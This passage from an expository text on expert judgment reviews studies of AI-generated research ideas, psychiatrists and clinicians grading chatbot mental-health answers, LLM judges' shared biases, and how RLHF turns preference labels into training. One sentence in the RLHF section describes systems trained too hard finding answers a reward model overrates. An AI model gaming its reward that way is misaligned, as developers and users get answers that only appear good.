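Accuracy can also be the wrong criterion for an intelligence report. If a report warns of an attack and the government uses the warning to prevent it, the forecast will look wrong. An agency can reduce this problem by asking analysts for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an attack if security stays as it is, but it can score only the forecasts whose conditions are met.

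### Research ideas before and after the work

Researchers can carry out research ideas and see what results, although there is no Brier score for them. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* with 43 ideas about how to prompt language models. Human experts had written 19, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had produced the other 24. Expert reviewers had already graded all 43 as written proposals.

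Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea from topics that researcher had chosen. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments, and each wrote a paper of at least four pages. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, graded the papers from 1 to 10, with four or five reviewers for each paper.

| | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
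|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher on all four scales as proposals. After execution, they scored lower on all four, but with only 43 ideas these differences were not statistically significant. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further than the other group's on every scale. Judged by the later grades, at least, the reviewers of the proposals had shared a bias in favour of the AI ideas.

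The written comments suggest where the bias came from. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that a method would work and graded the idea on that basis. Reviewers of the papers could see the results and also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high costs. For six AI ideas, the researchers had replaced an ambitious part of the plan, human evaluation of the models' output, with something cheaper. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusion.

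Within each group, too, the proposal grades barely predicted the paper grades. The overall scores correlated at −.09 for AI ideas and .16 for human ideas. Combining the two gives .02, with a 95 per cent interval from −.30 to .33. Noise in both sets of grades surely weakened these correlations. If the proposal grades had a reliability of .50 and the paper grades .67, about what two and four grant reviewers would achieve, respectively, then even perfectly correlated true scores would produce grades that correlated at only √(.50 × .67), or .58. That is still well above the interval, so noise of that size is probably not the whole explanation.

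This outcome is a weaker criterion than an election result because it is another panel's grades. The second reviewers came from a similar population and used a similar form, so they may have shared some of the first reviewers' tastes. Shared tastes would normally increase agreement between the two sets of grades, so the low correlations are more striking. The effectiveness score is the closest to a fact, since it reflects whether the method beat established alternatives in the experiments.

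Each idea also had only one trial, and a different researcher might have made a failed idea work. The researchers spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the others, though reviewers thought both groups had followed the original ideas about equally well and written equally good code. For a laboratory choosing which ideas deserve three months of someone's time, the result of one competent attempt is close to the right criterion. It is less suitable for judging ideas whose value might take years to appear.

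Random assignment is the study's main strength. A funder usually sees outcomes only for the proposals it graded highly, and this restriction of range makes the grades look less informative than they were. An organisation could learn a lot by funding a few randomly chosen proposals that its panel rejected.

### Neck surgery and later trials

Medical panels have done much better on one test of this kind. Carotid endarterectomy is an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck to prevent a stroke. Few trials had tested it in the 1980s. For *Derivation of clinical indications for carotid endarterectomy by an expert panel*, Merrick, Fink and colleagues (1987) asked nine nationally influential physicians to rate how appropriate the operation was for different indications, or types of case. The physicians rated 675 indications before they met and 864 after discussion.

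Randomised trials of the operation followed. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria* (Shekelle, Chassin and Park, 1998) compared their results with a panel's earlier ratings. The trials confirmed the ratings for 44 indications, which covered almost 30 per cent of the operations performed in 1981, and refuted none. The panel could not have known these results when it gave its ratings, so this is far better evidence of validity than agreement with a second panel would be.

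It is still evidence about a minority of operations, and the 44 confirmations are not 44 separate tests. One trial can settle many neighbouring indications at once. If all 44 had been independent, a perfect record would have made it unlikely that more than about 7 per cent of such ratings were wrong. If they rested on only five independent results, the limit would be about 45 per cent. We would also want to know how many of the 44 were cases on which most doctors already agreed, because a much less careful panel might have got those right as well. (Chassin and Park had also worked on the 1987 study, so two of the three people comparing the ratings with the trials had helped to produce ratings for this operation.)

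A trial's result may also be the wrong criterion for a particular hospital. Winslow, Solomon and colleagues (1991), in *The Appropriateness of Carotid Endarterectomy*, found that 9.8 per cent of patients in three areas of the United States had a stroke with lasting effects or died within 30 days of the operation. At that rate, they concluded, the risks would almost certainly outweigh the benefits even for patients with an appropriate indication. If the operation spares 8 patients in 100 a later stroke, it does more good than harm where surgeons harm 3 in 100, but not where they harm 9.8 in 100. A trial in hospitals with the lower rate would then confirm a rating of "appropriate" that is bad advice in hospitals with the higher rate.

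Ratings also go out of date as evidence accumulates. Halm, Chassin and colleagues report in *Revisiting the appropriateness of carotid endarterectomy* that use of the operation doubled across the United States after the trials, and they drew up a new list of 1,557 indications. The old panel's good record doesn't carry over to ratings of cases it never considered.

Panels can make their judgments easier to check by stating what they expect to happen. McClellan and Brook (1992), in *Appropriateness of Care*, asked the experts who had rated carotid surgery to estimate the probability of specific outcomes for 45 of the same indications, and compared ratings built from those estimates with the experts' overall judgments. A rating of 7 out of 9 combines a prediction about patients with an opinion about which risks are worth taking, so a bad result doesn't show which was wrong. A hospital with enough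 patient records can check an estimated probability of stroke or death against how often patients had a stroke or died, and doctors can then argue separately about how much risk to accept.

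## Using expert panels to grade AI outputs

Developers and researchers often ask a few professionals to grade an AI system's advice for safety. Two studies from 2026 did this for mental health. In one, three psychiatrists hardly agreed at all, while in the other, a group of clinicians grading conversations about suicide agreed well. Differences between the rubrics seem to explain at least as much of this gap as differences between the experts.

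### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

For the first study, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*) wrote prompts in which imaginary users describe problems such as heavy drinking, psychosis or thoughts of suicide, either openly or only through hints. Four AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each answered 90 prompts. Three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then separately graded all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

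| Factor | Reliability, one judge | Reliability, average of three | A's average grade | B's average grade | C's average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | .09 | .22 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | .16 | .37 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Size of potential harm | .19 | .41 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | .20 | .43 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | .20 | .44 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
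| Relevance | .26 | .51 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | .27 | .53 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | .30 | .56 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The psychiatrists disagreed more about the most dangerous subjects. Their grades differed from the panel's mean by an average of .60 points on answers about suicidal thoughts and on answers that might reinforce hallucinations, compared with .57 for self-harm and .46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant (p = .02), but ten categories make 45 possible pairs, and about one of those would differ that much by chance. The pattern is therefore at most suggestive, unless the researchers chose this pair in advance.

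In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different approaches to grading. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold answer as a failure. Expert C stressed that advice that suits one culture may be wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues regard these as coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and argue that neither averaging the grades nor hiring more judges can resolve the disagreement.

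### Strict judges and different rankings

The reliability figures in the table count differences in severity as error, along with other disagreement between the experts. Most of the disagreement on boundaries, which covers how clearly an answer states the AI's limits, came from differences in severity. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while Expert A's grades ranged from 3 to 5.

The three psychiatrists' average grades for boundaries had a variance of .82. Across answers, A's grades had a variance of about .5 and C's about .2. If B's variance was halfway between, the average is .35, and differences in severity (how harshly each psychiatrist grades) account for .82/(.82 + .35), or 70 per cent, of the variation in a single grade. Leaving severity out raises single-judge reliability from .09 to about .29. The psychiatrists still ranked the answers differently, but no more than they did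 on the other factors.

Differences in how harshly the judges graded also explain why Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was negative (−.20). Jafari and colleagues interpret this value as structured disagreement, with some judges scoring low when another scored high. But alpha compares the disagreement within each answer with the disagreement after shuffling the grades among answers. An answer's three grades always come from three different people, while shuffling sometimes puts two of the same person's grades together, and these tend to match. Alpha could therefore be negative even if all three judges ranked the answers identically, provided one was much harsher than the others. The intraclass correlation for boundaries was low but reliably above zero, so the psychiatrists' rankings were, on average, slightly alike.

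On active listening, by contrast, the psychiatrists disagreed mainly about which answers were better, and differences in severity hardly mattered. Their three average scores have a variance of only .04, and removing it would raise reliability from .30 to about .33 at most.

A larger pool would help with both problems if the target is the average view of psychiatrists. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of fifteen psychiatrists like these would have a reliability of .59 on boundaries and between .74 and .86 on the other seven factors. Reaching .80 on boundaries would require 42 psychiatrists, or about ten if each graded every answer and only the ranking of the answers mattered.

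Jafari and colleagues are right that adding more judges can't decide which standard an AI system ought to meet. The average grade for boundaries, 3.2, doesn't represent any psychiatrist's opinion, and a developer that trained a system to satisfy it would be adopting a compromise that none of them had proposed. If the developer needs a rule, it has to choose one and say whose it is. The panel can help by reporting how many experts favour each rule.

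### A gap in the rubric

The rubric's wording may also have contributed to the disagreement over boundaries. A grade of 2 meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a grade of 4 required a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation to seek professional care where needed. Many answers presumably did not fully match either grade, because they gave no disclaimer but also diagnosed nothing and suggested seeing a professional.

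A judge could reasonably give an answer with good advice but no disclaimer a 2 for the omission or a 4 for the advice. Of the 170 answers that A graded 4, C graded 163 as 2. C explained in the interview that a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, while A thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues attribute this to differing values, not to confusion about the rubric. The values do differ, but the psychiatrists also had to express two judgments in one number. If they had been asked separately whether the answer says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends suitable help, they would probably have nearly agreed on both. They could then have argued openly about how much a missing disclaimer matters.

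The harm grades fit the three philosophies less neatly than the interviews do. On the rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. C gave the highest grades on both harm factors, and so saw the least harm of the three judges, but gave the lowest grades for empathy and boundaries. Jafari and colleagues take C's harm grades to mean that C saw the most harm, and cite them as evidence of a unified outlook. Unless C also used the scale backwards, the grades are evidence against one. B, whose philosophy was supposedly about engagement, saw more harm than A, who put safety first.

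### What three people can show about a profession

Jafari and colleagues showed with three psychiatrists that certified experts using a shared rubric can disagree badly, a result they call an existence proof that needs replication. They chose the three for their different specialties and outlooks, which made disagreements easier to find but makes the panel a poor guide to how common they are. If one psychiatrist in three insists on an explicit disclaimer, the 95 per cent interval for the share of the profession that would do so runs from 1 to 91 per cent.

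The study reports much narrower intervals, such as .05 to .12 for the reliability of boundaries. These presumably come from resampling the 360 answers, in which case they show only how precisely the study measured these three psychiatrists. A different panel of three might include nobody as strict as C, or it might include two people that strict.

Each psychiatrist also graded every answer only once, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement about rankings reflects lasting convictions and how much is the ordinary inconsistency that Mrs Bryant found in her own marking. C's near-uniform grades for boundaries do look like a settled standard. For active listening, the interviews alone don't show that the differences are principled, because people can describe a sensible approach and still apply it unevenly.

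### Clinicians who agreed about suicide risk

The second study found much higher agreement on the subject that had divided the psychiatrists. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, a procedure for checking whether a chatbot responds safely to a user at risk of suicide. An AI model played the user in 30 conversations with each of three general-purpose chatbots. Six clinicians from Spring Health, a mental health company, graded the conversations, with three grading each one.

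| | Psychiatrists | VERA-MH clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 360 single answers | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Grades | 1 to 5 on eight factors | Four categories on five aspects of safety |
| Basis of the grade | An overall description of each level | 30 questions about specific behaviour |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training and practice, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
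| Krippendorff's alpha, all scales together | .15 | .77 |

The VERA-MH clinicians were unanimous on 336 of 450 grades and split two to one on 113. Their questions were mostly about things a reader can point to in the text, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts or given specific crisis resources. The psychiatrists had to judge, for example, whether an answer conveyed "deep understanding and compassion".

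The VERA-MH rubric also settled the question that divided A and C before grading began. Clinicians must give the middle grade, "suboptimal but low potential for harm", to a chatbot that never tells the user it is an AI, whether they think a disclaimer is pointless or essential. Agreement of .77 therefore shows that these clinicians can apply the standard consistently, but not that other clinicians would choose it. Support for the standard comes from clinical guidelines and from a public consultation in which outside experts, developers and people with experience of mental illness commented.

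Part of the difference between .15 and .77 may also come from the items. The clinicians used the whole range of grades, rating 31 per cent of items "best practice" and 24 per cent "high potential for harm". The psychiatrists' grades for harm averaged well over 4 out of 5, and judges agree less when most items are similar. Combining the scales raises both figures, because judges can agree that chatbots generally do worse on one aspect than on another. The psychiatrists' eight separate alphas average only .03. In VERA-MH, agreement also varied by aspect and was weakest on guiding the user to human care, where the clinicians were not unanimous in 34 per cent of conversations.

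When two clinicians graded a conversation differently, one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm" in 27.5 per cent of cases. The rubric bases the grade on the worst listed behaviour found in the conversation, so a different answer to one of the 30 questions can move the grade from the top category to the bottom. A developer should read both clinicians' answers to the individual questions before acting on such a grade.

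All six clinicians and everyone who wrote the study worked for Spring Health. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that shared procedures and risk guidelines may have inflated agreement. Having clinicians from a public hospital or a crisis line grade a sample of the same conversations would show how much of the .77 agreement is specific to Spring Health.

Even a broad panel could assess only these conversations. The simulated users were based on ten profiles, all of adults, and clinicians rated how realistically they communicated at 2.9 out of 5 on average. The clinicians judged in only 36.5 per cent of ratings that the user disclosed suicidal thoughts as openly as the researchers had intended. No one yet knows whether chatbots with good grades are safer for real users.

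### Averaging fifteen counselling experts

In a Japanese study, individual experts agreed with each other about as little as the psychiatrists had, but the reported reliability was much higher because it was for the experts' average scores. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) collected 18 counselling sessions in which AI models played both counsellor and client. Fifteen counselling experts graded the sessions from 1 to 5 on overall quality and on four skills from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out clients' own reasons to change. Eight to ten experts judged each session.

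| Scale | One expert | Average of 15 | Average of 9, by Spearman-Brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out reasons to change | .20 | .79 | .69 |
| Partnership with the client | .26 | .84 | .76 |
| Empathy | .20 | .79 | .69 |
| Overall quality | .25 | .84 | .75 |
| Softening reasons not to change | .03 | .30 | .22 |

Kiuchi and colleagues make clear that the fifteen experts never all graded the same session, so the last column is a better guide to the averages they used than the figures for fifteen experts. On four of the scales, nine experts whose individual ratings agree very little still produce a fairly repeatable average. By design, the experts had no joint training on the scales, so their averages may also depend less on one trainer's taste than a closely coached panel's would.

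Averaging the experts' scores failed on the fifth scale because they had almost nothing to grade. A counsellor can soften a client's reasons for not changing only if the client offers some, and the simulated clients rarely resisted. At a single-judge reliability of .03, a panel would need about 130 experts to reach .80, and it might need far more because the interval around .03 includes zero. Rewriting the clients to be more stubborn would be cheaper and probably work better.

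When experts grade AI outputs, the researchers have often generated the items themselves, and a common danger is that the items give the experts no chance to apply their standards. Low agreement may be due to this, or to experts holding different standards, for example on boundaries. Reading twenty of the items before recruiting the panel would reveal whether the items are the problem.

### A jury that matched the panel

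Experts are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use large language models (LLMs) as judges instead. They usually justify this by showing that the LLM judges match a human panel. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, also compared how closely the LLM judges and a second human panel each matched the first panel.

One study used 300 cases from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. For each case, two specialists studied the records and scans, agreed on a diagnosis, and graded one AI model's diagnosis from 1 to 5 on four scales. A jury of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1) then graded the same AI diagnoses by comparing them with the specialists' diagnoses. Another human panel regraded 30 of the AI diagnoses in a similar way, without seeing the patients' records.

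| Match with the first panel's grades | Jury: rank correlation | Second panel: rank correlation | Jury: weighted kappa | Second panel: weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | .68 | .40 | .44 | .41 |
| Alternative diagnoses | .52 | .11 | .22 | .15 |
| Reasoning | .66 | .31 | .40 | .31 |
| Patient safety | .52 | .29 | .33 | .32 |

The jury agreed with the first panel much more closely than the second panel did when agreement was measured by rank correlation. The jury's advantage was small when measured by kappa, and it almost disappeared on diagnosis and safety. The jury graded about one point lower than the specialists, which reduces kappa but doesn't affect rank correlation.

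The comparison is also uneven. The jury's figures come from 300 diagnoses and the second panel's from 30, so the 95 per cent interval around the second panel's .40 runs from about .05 to .67. The jury's grade was the mean of three models' grades, which removes some of their separate errors. The first panel had worked through each patient's file, so its grades may reflect details that the second panel couldn't have known. The jury hadn't seen the files either, which makes its performance more impressive. A fairer test would give a second pair of specialists the full records and compare the jury with them on the same cases.

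If the jury really is the better match, it is good at predicting how these specialists would grade, and a hospital could use it to extend their judgments to thousands of diagnoses they have no time to read. Bassett and colleagues used it this way for ten AI models. The correlation of .68 also implies that the specialists' grades for diagnosis had a reliability of at least .68², or .46, because a correlation can't exceed the square root of reliability.

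The jury may still be unable to recognise a correct diagnosis, because it graded each AI diagnosis by its resemblance to the specialists' diagnosis. Where the specialists were wrong, a jury that matched them perfectly would penalise the right answer. There is some reason to think the specialists were sometimes wrong. The researchers sent 20 cases on which the AI models and the specialists disagreed most to more senior panels, and report evidence that the models had done better than the first panel. These were extreme cases, and the senior panels could see both diagnoses, so the result is weak evidence about the other 280 cases. But on those 20, a jury that disagreed with the first panel may have been the better judge.

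### Why LLM judges agree with one another

Repeated grades from one LLM judge agree closely, but this does not show that they are accurate. In the VERA-MH study, Bentley and colleagues ran each of four LLM judges five times on the same conversations, and agreement between each judge's runs was .92 to .98. Rerunning a judge is like having one examiner mark the same scripts again, so averaging the runs does not remove the judge's biases.

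Agreement between different models is better evidence, but models can share biases too. In the counselling study, for example, Kiuchi and colleagues had four LLM judges grade the 18 sessions: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. All four graded overall quality 1.2 to 1.9 points higher than the experts did on a five-point scale, and softening reasons not to change 0.9 to 1.5 points higher.

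The LLM judges were more lenient than the experts, and on overall quality they also disagreed with them about which sessions were better, so subtracting a constant would not fix those grades. In six sessions, the AI counsellor had only a minimal instruction. In six others, the same model followed a structured prompt that required it to reflect the client's words back twice before each question.

| Average grade for overall quality | Minimal instruction | Structured prompt |
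|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 |
| Average of the four LLM judges | 4.45 | 4.25 |

The experts clearly preferred the structured sessions, but a jury of the four LLM judges would have preferred the minimal ones. In one minimal session, the counsellor began advising a man in his sixties after two replies, he accepted the advice at once, and they spent most of the remaining time exchanging thanks and encouragement. In their written reasons, the LLM judges often praised a respectful tone, orderly structure and quick progress towards a plan. The experts complained of premature advice and shallow attention to the client's feelings.

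In the three-part model, a preference for polite and orderly conversation is shared bias if all four models have it, so adding a fifth model with the same preference would not bring the jury closer to the experts' view. This preference may come from similar methods of training on human labels as well as similar training text.

The LLM judges' bias depended on the scale. On partnership with the client, all four rated the structured sessions higher, as the experts did, and Claude Opus 4.8's average rating was within a tenth of a point of the experts'. But even on this scale, consistent ratings weren't always close to the experts'. Agreement between Fable 5's repeated ratings was .93 on partnership and .96 on drawing out reasons to change, yet it rated partnership 0.37 points higher than the experts did.

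LLM judges can also be too strict. The jury in the hospital study was about a point stricter than the specialists. Bassett and colleagues corrected this by fitting a curve that converts the jury's grades to the specialists' scale. Such a curve corrects the level of the grades but never places a lower-graded answer above a higher-graded one, so it can't fix a disagreement like the one over the counselling sessions. A curve fitted to diagnoses would also push counselling grades in the wrong direction.

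The three models on that jury ranked the ten AI systems in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least .89, and didn't favour systems from their own companies. But all three compared the diagnoses with the same specialists' answers, so any errors in those answers would have skewed all three rankings in the same direction.

VERA-MH provides a milder case, perhaps because the judges had a list of specific behaviours to look for. GPT-4o disagreed with individual clinicians on 232 of 1,350 paired grades, and the clinicians disagreed with one another on 229 of 1,350. By that measure it was as good a stand-in as another clinician from the company. (Its alpha of .81 with the clinicians' majority looks better than their .77 with one another, but a majority of three is a steadier standard than any one of them.)

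Even here, slight evidence suggests that the LLM judges share a bias. The four judges agreed with the clinicians' majority at .80 on average, and the Spearman-Brown formula puts the reliability of three clinicians' pooled judgment at about .91. If the models had nothing in common beyond what the clinicians also saw, two of them should agree at about .80²/.91, or .70, but they agreed at .78 on average. The calculation is rough because it treats alpha as a correlation, and the margins of error are wide enough that the difference may be due to chance.

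A good overall figure can also hide the most important errors. When most of the clinicians saw high potential for harm, the LLM judges agreed in 77 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the model, so they missed roughly one dangerous response in five. If a company used these judges to decide which conversations a clinician should read, it would never look at most of the dangerous responses they missed.

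The company can find out how many it is missing by having clinicians also grade a random sample of the conversations that the LLM judges passed. The sample should include conversations on which every LLM judge agreed, because disagreement between the judges won't reveal a mistake they all make.

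## Human preference labels used to train AI systems

Developers use human judgments to train AI systems as well as grade them. A judge reads two answers to the same message and picks the better one, and the record of that choice is a preference label. The developer turns thousands of labels into a scoring rule, then trains the system to give answers that score well. If the judges share a bias, the system learns it, and training can make the bias far stronger than it was in the answers the judges saw.

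### From two answers to a trained system

Developers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used it to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT:

1. Contractors, from a team of about 40, wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
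2. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. From these pairs OpenAI fitted a reward model, a second AI model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward.
3. The system answered new prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and an algorithm adjusted the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person judged the answers at this stage.

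The reward model rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

probability that a judge prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent. The developer fits the model by making the judges' actual labels as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between rewards, so nobody can tell from the labels whether both answers were excellent or both were terrible.

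In step 3, the system doesn't simply maximise the reward. It maximises

reward − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

The second term penalizes the system for drifting from the version produced in step 1. Ouyang and colleagues added it because a system trained too hard to maximize the reward finds answers that the reward model overrates. Some newer methods train directly on the pairs without a separate reward model, but Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that nearly all the same questions about the judges apply to them.

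A preference dataset can differ from an expert grading panel in who judges, how many people judge each item, and how many items are judged. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with its models. At each turn the worker saw two answers and chose one to continue with, so a pair normally got a single label, from the person who had written the message. Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons, far more items than a small panel grades.

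With one label per pair, nobody can calculate agreement between judges from the training data. Averaging still happens, but across pairs instead of judges. A thousand comparisons can show that judges tend to prefer answers with examples, because their errors on individual pairs largely cancel out. Tastes that most judges share do not cancel out, and neither does one person's taste if that person supplies thousands of labels. Early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80 per cent of the data.

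A grading panel also usually grades work that already exists. The reward model's scores change what the system writes next.

### Early agreement rates

Bai and colleagues checked some of the labels afterwards and found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63 per cent of comparisons. The check used 320 samples, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 58 to 68 per cent. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mistakenly give the 63 per cent figure as the agreement among the annotators themselves.

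At OpenAI, the judges who supplied the training labels agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 77.3 per cent for a separate group who supplied none. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that they agreed with the hired judges nearly as often.

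Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so agreement rates of 63, 72.6 and 77.3 per cent correspond to kappas of about .26, .45 and .55. Agreement depends heavily on how different the two answers are, and the companies used different prompts and models, so these rates don't show that OpenAI had better judges.

OpenAI recruited a separate group of judges to test whether its results depended on the judges who had supplied the training labels. These held-out judges came from the same vendors but took no screening test. Like the training judges, they strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. In a second test, Ouyang and colleagues split the training judges into five groups and trained reward models on labels from four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the labels from judges they had trained on and 69.6 per cent of those from the group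 left out.

The small drop of 2.8 points is good evidence that other contractors from the same vendors would have produced a similar system, but not evidence about people those vendors would not hire. OpenAI acknowledged in a post about the work that its procedure did not guarantee alignment with the preferences of any broader group.

The judges also hadn't written the prompts, so they had to guess what each user wanted. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those were what it really cared about. The training labels could therefore have been perfectly reliable and still have measured the wrong thing.

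### What 63 per cent agreement leaves undetermined

Suppose any two judges from one pool agree on 63 per cent of pairs. If every judge has the same probability p of choosing the more popular answer, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals .63 when p is .755. Three very different situations produce this result:

| | Votes from many judges | Same judge asked again about the same pair |
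|---|---|---|
| One answer is better, and each judge finds it 75.5% of the time | 75.5 to 24.5 on every pair | Gives the same label 63% of the time |
| Neither answer is better, but 75.5% of people firmly prefer A and 24.5% firmly prefer B | 75.5 to 24.5 on every pair | Gives the same label every time |
| 26% of pairs have an obvious winner, and judges guess on the rest | Unanimous on 26% of pairs, evenly split on 74% | Gives the same label 63% of the time |

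More judges per pair would expose the guessing, but would not distinguish fallible judges from a divided public. For that, the developer has to ask the same people again or check the answers against something outside the panel. (Anthropic's 63 per cent compares two groups, so p need not be the same for both. If the researchers found the better answer 90 per cent of the time, the crowdworkers would have found it only 66 per cent of the time.)

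The reward model is fitted in the same way whether labels split because judges make mistakes or because people's preferences differ. If 75.5 per cent of labels favour A, the best-fitting gap between the rewards for A and B is log(.755/.245), or 1.13. In theory, the training in step 3 multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If A and B started out equally likely, the trained system gives A 75.5 per cent of the time when β is 1, matching the split in the labels, but gives B only about once in 77,000 answers when β is .1.

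The developer wants near-certainty if B is a mistake, but if a quarter of the public prefers B, training has made the answer they want almost impossible to get.

### Three roles for a label

Whether that outcome is acceptable depends on why the developer asked people. Coyne distinguishes three roles for judges. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can give evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can act with the public's authority, like a small legislature, so that their decisions bind the developer because of who made them, not because they are likely to be right.

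| Role | Coyne's example | Suitable judges | What would make the labels valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Should the system sound excited or neutral? | People who choose as the designers would | A match with labels the designers made themselves |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | People who know the subject | A match with the facts |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat this lyric? | A representative sample | A match with the spread of views in the community |
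| The public's authority | Should the system take a stance on a political controversy? | A random, representative group | Fair selection, and a developer that accepts the result |

Coyne argues that agreement statistics suit the first two rows but not the last two, where there is no reason to expect people to agree. Coyne is right that agreement should not be the goal there, because a sample of the public becomes less representative if the developer removes dissenters. But reliability still matters in the third row, because the developer needs enough people to estimate their average view precisely, as with the general readers who compared human and AI prose.

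Coyne places OpenAI's work in the first row. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences as researchers, and they marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. Coyne classes Anthropic's labels as evidence. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and chose workers for the quality of their conversations instead of their agreement. They hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd, but about 20 people supplied most of the early data.

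Neither project kept strictly to one role. OpenAI also asked applicants how well they could recognise speech that different groups would find sensitive, which treats them as witnesses rather than stand-ins for the researchers. Coyne worries most about developers who say their system reflects what people want while choosing the judges, writing the instructions and overruling the results. The public then seems to share responsibility for decisions the company made.

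### Disagreement as noise and as information

Developers have reasonable grounds for averaging out disagreement among judges. In many comparisons, one answer is plainly better, and a judge who picks the other has probably misread something. A chatbot also has to respond to users' questions, so even a developer who records the full range of opinions must decide what the system should do.

Disagreement among judges is worth keeping in the data because the average may match no judge's actual preference. If most judges want blunt medical answers and a minority wants gentle ones, a developer could let users choose or have the system ask, but only if the developer knows about the split and doesn't just have the majority label. Several research teams have proposed reward models that represent different groups separately, or training that protects the group the system serves worst.

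Some disagreement arises because one question combines two, rather than from error or a difference in values. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65 per cent of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they labelled helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety, which still left disagreement on about a third of pairs. They also agreed more with the researchers. A judge who must choose between a useful but risky answer and a safe but useless one has to decide how much each quality matters, as the three psychiatrists did when one grade covered both disclaimers and referrals. Splitting the question removes that decision from the label, but the developer still has to make it when combining the two scores.

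### Judges who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether the judges had a preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that many answer differently when asked again.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined how consistently people scored AI answers in PRISM, a dataset with scores up to 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello", a simple greeting and offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 683 near-identical items that the same person had scored twice, 136 (20 per cent) received scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers also report a much higher figure, 56 per cent, for the typical PRISM judge. That figure seems to come from a larger pool of similar prompts to which the AI may have given different answers,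 which can deserve different scores.

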